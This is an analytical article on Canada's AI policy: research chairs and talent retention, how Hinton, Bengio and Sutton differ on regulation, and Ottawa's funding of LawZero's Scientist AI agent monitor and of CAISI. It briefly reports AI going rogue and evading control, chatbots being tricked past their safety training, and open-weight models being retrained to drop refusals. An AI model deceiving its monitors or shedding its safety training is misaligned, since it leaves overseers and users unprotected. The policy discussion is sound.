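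In AI for All, the government gave more weight to the immigration rules, pay, compute and capital that other countries offer. A research chair helps a little with pay but hardly at all with immigration, compute or capital.

Both sides are probably right about different people. A professor who leaves for xAI can expect a salary and computing power that no Canadian university can match, and another $46,000 a year is unlikely to change their mind. But two of the three destinations the institutes named, ETH Zurich and MIT, are universities, which compete with salaries, students and research money. A chair provides these too, so chairs should work better against foreign universities than against technology companies.

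The Goldenberg recruits' comments offer some support for this. Chloé Arson, an engineer moving to McGill, told University Affairs that the United States currently has no large-scale funding for projects like hers. Katy Backes Kozhimannil, who is going to Calgary, praised the length of the award. Others mentioned political interference in American science. None of these people works mainly on AI, though, and Canada is offering them far more than a CIFAR chair provides.

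There is little direct evidence on retention. Over 150 people have held a CIFAR chair and 143 hold one now, so at least eight have left the programme. They may have moved abroad, joined a company, retired or reached the end of a term. CIFAR reports that more than 250 graduate students finish their studies at the institutes each year, but it does not give the share who stay in Canada. ISED found that 61% of chairholders had considered a similar job abroad, but this finding covers only people who stayed. A better test would compare chairholders with equally strong professors who never got a chair.

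CIFAR and the government often point out that the chairs are the third-highest-impact AI research group in the world. Officials said in their December briefing that the ranking is per researcher, and that the chairs come behind Google and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. The result is impressive, but CIFAR chooses chairs for their research records, so they ought to do well against organizations that count all their staff. The ranking also can't show whether the money kept anyone in Canada.

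Two cases from the May renewals show how hard it is to judge what the chairs achieve. Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski used to lead an Edmonton laboratory for Google's DeepMind. The company closed it, but all three are still at the University of Alberta. The chairs may have helped keep them there, but so did their permanent university jobs. Jeff Clune also kept his chair, at the University of British Columbia, after co-founding Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that investors valued at US$4 billion in its first funding round. CIFAR counts him as a researcher Canada has retained, but his chair gives the government no say over where the company grows.

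## Hinton, Bengio and Sutton: praise and disagreement

Solomon often cites Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton to support his plans, but the three disagree about what governments should do. Hinton and Bengio want governments to regulate AI developers and to pay for research on keeping AI under control. Sutton opposes regulation. Ottawa has promised a lot of money for this research and has done much less to bind developers by law.

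### How Solomon uses their names

When Solomon promotes AI for All, he cites the scientists as evidence that Canada has a head start in AI. Toronto Life reported that, at a Toronto event after the strategy's launch, he argued that the country was entering the AI race from a position of strength and gave Hinton as an example.

Solomon also cites the three scientists as a reason for researchers to come to Canada. On 2 February 2026, an MP asked how the government would bring top talent to Canada quickly. Solomon replied that it was building on three institutes "churning out the best and the brightest", and said that Hinton, Bengio and Sutton headed them (openparliament.ca). None of the three men heads any of these institutes; Bengio, for example, is Mila's founder and scientific advisor (Mila, 2026).

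Solomon also praises Bengio to justify spending. At a Vancouver press conference on 10 November 2026, he called Bengio "the most cited scientist in the world" and said Bengio was "really worried about this very issue", meaning AI that escapes human control. *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (Jäger, 2026) also quotes Solomon as saying that Bengio "runs" Mila, which repeats the February mistake. But this was more substantial praise, because Solomon cited Bengio's warnings as well as his reputation.

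Hinton told senators in February 2026 about a student who left the Vector Institute, where he could have 100 GPUs (the chips that train AI models) to himself. The student went to work for Elon Musk, where he could get 100,000. "There's no way Canada can do that," Hinton said. A famous colleague may help attract a young researcher to Toronto, but probably won't outweigh a thousandfold difference in compute.

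### What Hinton wants

In June 2025, Hinton was due to meet Solomon, the new minister, and urge him to regulate AI, Castaldo (2025) reported in the Globe and Mail article *‘Potentially very dangerous’*. Hinton's worries included misinformation, job losses and more advanced cyberattacks. Canada had no general AI law because the previous government's bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, had died in January when the parliamentary session ended. Neither man seems to have said publicly what came of the meeting.

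Hinton gave a fuller list of requests on 26 February 2026, in testimony that appears in the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology's *Evidence* (2026):

- Companies should have to test chatbots thoroughly before release and disclose both the tests and the results.
- Canada should form alliances with Europe, South Korea and other mid-sized powers, so that together they can insist on this testing.
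- Governments should fund far more research on how people could stay safe alongside AI more intelligent than they are. Hinton guessed that 1% of AI researchers, or fewer, work on the problem.
- Governments should prepare for mass unemployment and work out what to tax if many people lose their jobs.

He said the tests should check whether a chatbot encourages children to kill themselves, and how easily a user can trick it into ignoring its safety training, for example to get instructions for a bomb. He said releasing a chatbot without very extensive testing on suicide "ought to be a crime".

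The alliance matters because Canada is a small market. If Canada alone demanded tests, an American company could ignore the demand or leave. If Europe demanded them too, the company would lose far more by staying away, and it would rather sell one chatbot everywhere than build a separate version for each market. The United States might then get safer products, or even rules of its own, without its government wanting them. Hinton could not say whether Canada could keep unapproved chatbots out, and he called himself "a complete amateur at policy".

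He doesn't want to stop AI development in general. "I don't believe in slowing it down," he told the senators, because AI will be too useful in health care, education and most industries. At a conference in Geneva, he complained that opponents of regulation describe it as a brake when, in his view, they want "a very fast car with no steering wheel" (Digital Journal, 2026).

His fourth request fits badly with AI for All. The government wants most businesses to adopt AI, while Hinton expects technology companies to recover their investment mainly by replacing workers. He said the government had offered to consult him while it was preparing the strategy, but he had been too busy, "so that's my fault".

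### Bengio and Sutton

Bengio also supports regulation, according to Castaldo, and Hinton told the senators that Bengio had put much more effort than he had into working with international organizations. The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* covered an earlier open letter that both men signed. Judging by the headline, the signatories wanted both rules and research. Both men later joined a call to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hinton's support for that ban is a little hard to reconcile with his remark about slowing AI down, unless the remark was about ordinary uses of AI and not the more dangerous kind of system the ban would cover.

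On 8 October 2026, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, a post addressed to staff at the firms building the most advanced models. His advice makes most sense if safety staff can't change much from the inside, in which case governments shouldn't expect much from the companies' voluntary promises either. The post could also help Canada recruit, because Bengio's LawZero wants to grow to more than 200 staff.

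Sutton disagrees with both of them. BetaKit reported that he has called AI doomers, who predict catastrophe, "out of line". In June 2025 he watched from the front row as Hinton debated Nick Frosst, a Cohere co-founder who had worked with Hinton at Google. Hinton later told the senators that his friends with a chatbot company "won't like me" for wanting strict testing. He was probably referring to Cohere, in which Ottawa has since agreed to invest.

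Solomon lists the three scientists together, but they would give him contradictory advice. Their achievements show that Canada is good at AI research, but aren't evidence for or against regulating AI.

### Has Solomon changed his emphasis?

Solomon started out closer to Sutton. In June 2025 he said that Canada should move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". He described the rules he did want as "light, tight, right". That December, a member of a Commons committee summarized Solomon's position as putting economic benefits ahead of regulation and asked Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, for his opinion. According to openparliament.ca, Leahy replied that focusing on the positives was "more profitable and more fun".

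By late 2026 Solomon was talking about the dangers much more:

- **9 September.** A researcher had just resigned from the American developer Anthropic, warning that people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all". Solomon said such warnings weren't new but that there were "real concerns". He pointed to privacy legislation and to technical solutions, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026).
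- **22 September.** He said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before release. The source is The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).
- **23 September.** He said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on safety. Asked whether it was leading, he cited proposed rules for chatbots and the money for Bengio's work, as reported in The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026).
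- **10 November.** In Vancouver he called the "alignment problem" a real concern. He explained it as AI that people expect to do one thing but that "goes rogue and does something else".

His emphasis has clearly changed. In 2025 he treated Canada as having too many warnings, but in November 2026 he was repeating one. Prime Minister Mark Carney probably influenced part of the change, since he had publicly backed the idea of the board before Solomon discussed it with the G7. The public alarm that September must also have made the subject hard to avoid.

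Solomon had already backed safety research in July 2025, only weeks after the "over-indexing" remark, when he announced that Canada would join a British project on alignment. According to the Government of Canada (2025), the project offered researchers grants of up to $1.8 million, computing resources and access to private investors, and Bengio was on its advisory board. Canada itself pledged only $1 million, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

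The legislation has changed less than the speeches. In Vancouver, Solomon listed rights to have personal data deleted and deepfakes taken down, a ban on surveillance pricing (using people's data to set the prices they see), and a digital regulator with "teeth". These measures could protect people from real harms, but none would stop a company from releasing a model its developers can't control.

### The money for LawZero and CAISI

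LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to monitor AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI predicts how likely it is to cause harm, and the action goes ahead only if the risk is low enough. LawZero is designing the system without memory or goals, to make it less likely to deceive anyone.

Bengio started LawZero with philanthropic money, and it had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). On 19 February 2026, Solomon said in New Delhi that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, but he gave no sum (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). An unnamed source put the amount under discussion at more than $100 million, according to The Gentle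 Light, a news-summary site.

On 16 September, at that year's ALL IN conference, LawZero (2026) announced a joint commitment of "up to" $300 million from Canada and Germany. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open a Berlin office and secure computing capacity in Canada with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. A week later, Solomon gave Canada's share as $150 million. Jäger gives $150 million as the two countries' combined total, probably confusing it with Canada's half.

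The two governments do not appear to have announced a final agreement. On 3 November, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) still described the funding as "recent announcements" to invest. No terms have been published, so it is unclear how much LawZero is certain to receive, over what period and on what conditions.

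The commitment is still large. The full $300 million would be roughly six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025. Canada's half is more than the $130 million that AI for All promised the three national institutes together for commercialization, but less than a tenth of the maximum investment in Cohere.

Solomon also said in November that the government had put "another $50 million" into the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), the federal body that funds and conducts research on AI risks. That doubles the $50 million Ottawa set aside in 2024 to create it. He said CAISI's work covered model testing, evaluation and release, and incident reporting.

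The money for LawZero also fits Solomon's economic plans. In his statement on the September funding, he said that investing in "homegrown innovation like Scientist AI" strengthened Canada's sovereign AI capacity. Mila's *Canada’s national AI strategy* notes that the government presented LawZero and Cohere as domestic champions in AI for All. Bengio, however, set LawZero up as a non-profit partly to protect it from government and market pressure. That will be harder if two governments provide most of its budget. There is no sign yet that the money has made him more cautious. He published his October post three weeks after the announcement, although it criticized companies and not the governments funding LawZero.

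### Can research replace regulation?

Research can show developers how to build a safer system or find a dangerous one, and a law can require them to use those findings. Even if Scientist AI works, a company could decide not to install it because it costs money to run or slows an agent down. CAISI may find a serious fault in a model, but Solomon has not said that it could make the company fix the fault or delay the release.

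Research still has to come first for some risks. Hinton told the senators that nobody knows how to keep control of AI that is more intelligent than people, so a law can't order companies to apply a solution. This is the best argument for Solomon's approach, and it supports his claim in Vancouver that solving alignment means having "to build better AI". It is a weaker argument against testing chatbots, because companies can already check whether a chatbot gives a suicidal teenager dangerous advice, and a government could require them to publish what they find.

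| Request | Who makes it | Government response by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More research on controlling AI | Hinton and Bengio | Up to $150 million for LawZero and $50 million more for CAISI |
| Compulsory chatbot tests with published results | Hinton | Proposed chatbot rules, but apparently no announced duty to test before release |
| Joint pressure from mid-sized countries | Hinton | A proposed Technology Stability Board |
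| A ban on developing superintelligence | Hinton and Bengio | No announced support |
| Little or no regulation of AI | Sutton | No general AI law, but bills on privacy and online harms from AI |

The government has therefore answered the request for research fairly well, but not the requests for binding rules. The board could narrow the gap if its members agreed to keep untested models off their markets. But Solomon and Carney want to base it on the Financial Stability Board, through which countries coordinate their financial rules. That body can't impose its recommendations, so each member has to carry them out itself. Canada would probably still need its own law to compel an American developer to submit a model for testing.

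### Open-source models

Hinton and the government also differ on open-source models. Before Solomon took office, Hinton called for a ban on them, The Logic's *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* reported. He also compared releasing them to selling nuclear weapons at RadioShack. Solomon has since assigned Mila to develop open-source AI with Mozilla.

In his Senate testimony, Hinton did not repeat the call for a ban, but his technical objection hasn't changed. He said that a model's safety training is "pretty easy to overcome", particularly if the developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. People can then run the model on their own computers and train it to answer questions it used to refuse. The developer can't take back the copies or cut off a user who misuses one.

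Open models have an obvious attraction for Solomon because a Canadian company or hospital can run one without depending on a foreign supplier. The risk depends on what Mila releases. A small translation model would give a criminal little help, while a very capable general model could give much more. Testing before release would matter most for the general model, since nobody could recall it afterwards. Solomon does not appear to have said what tests Mila's models will have to pass.
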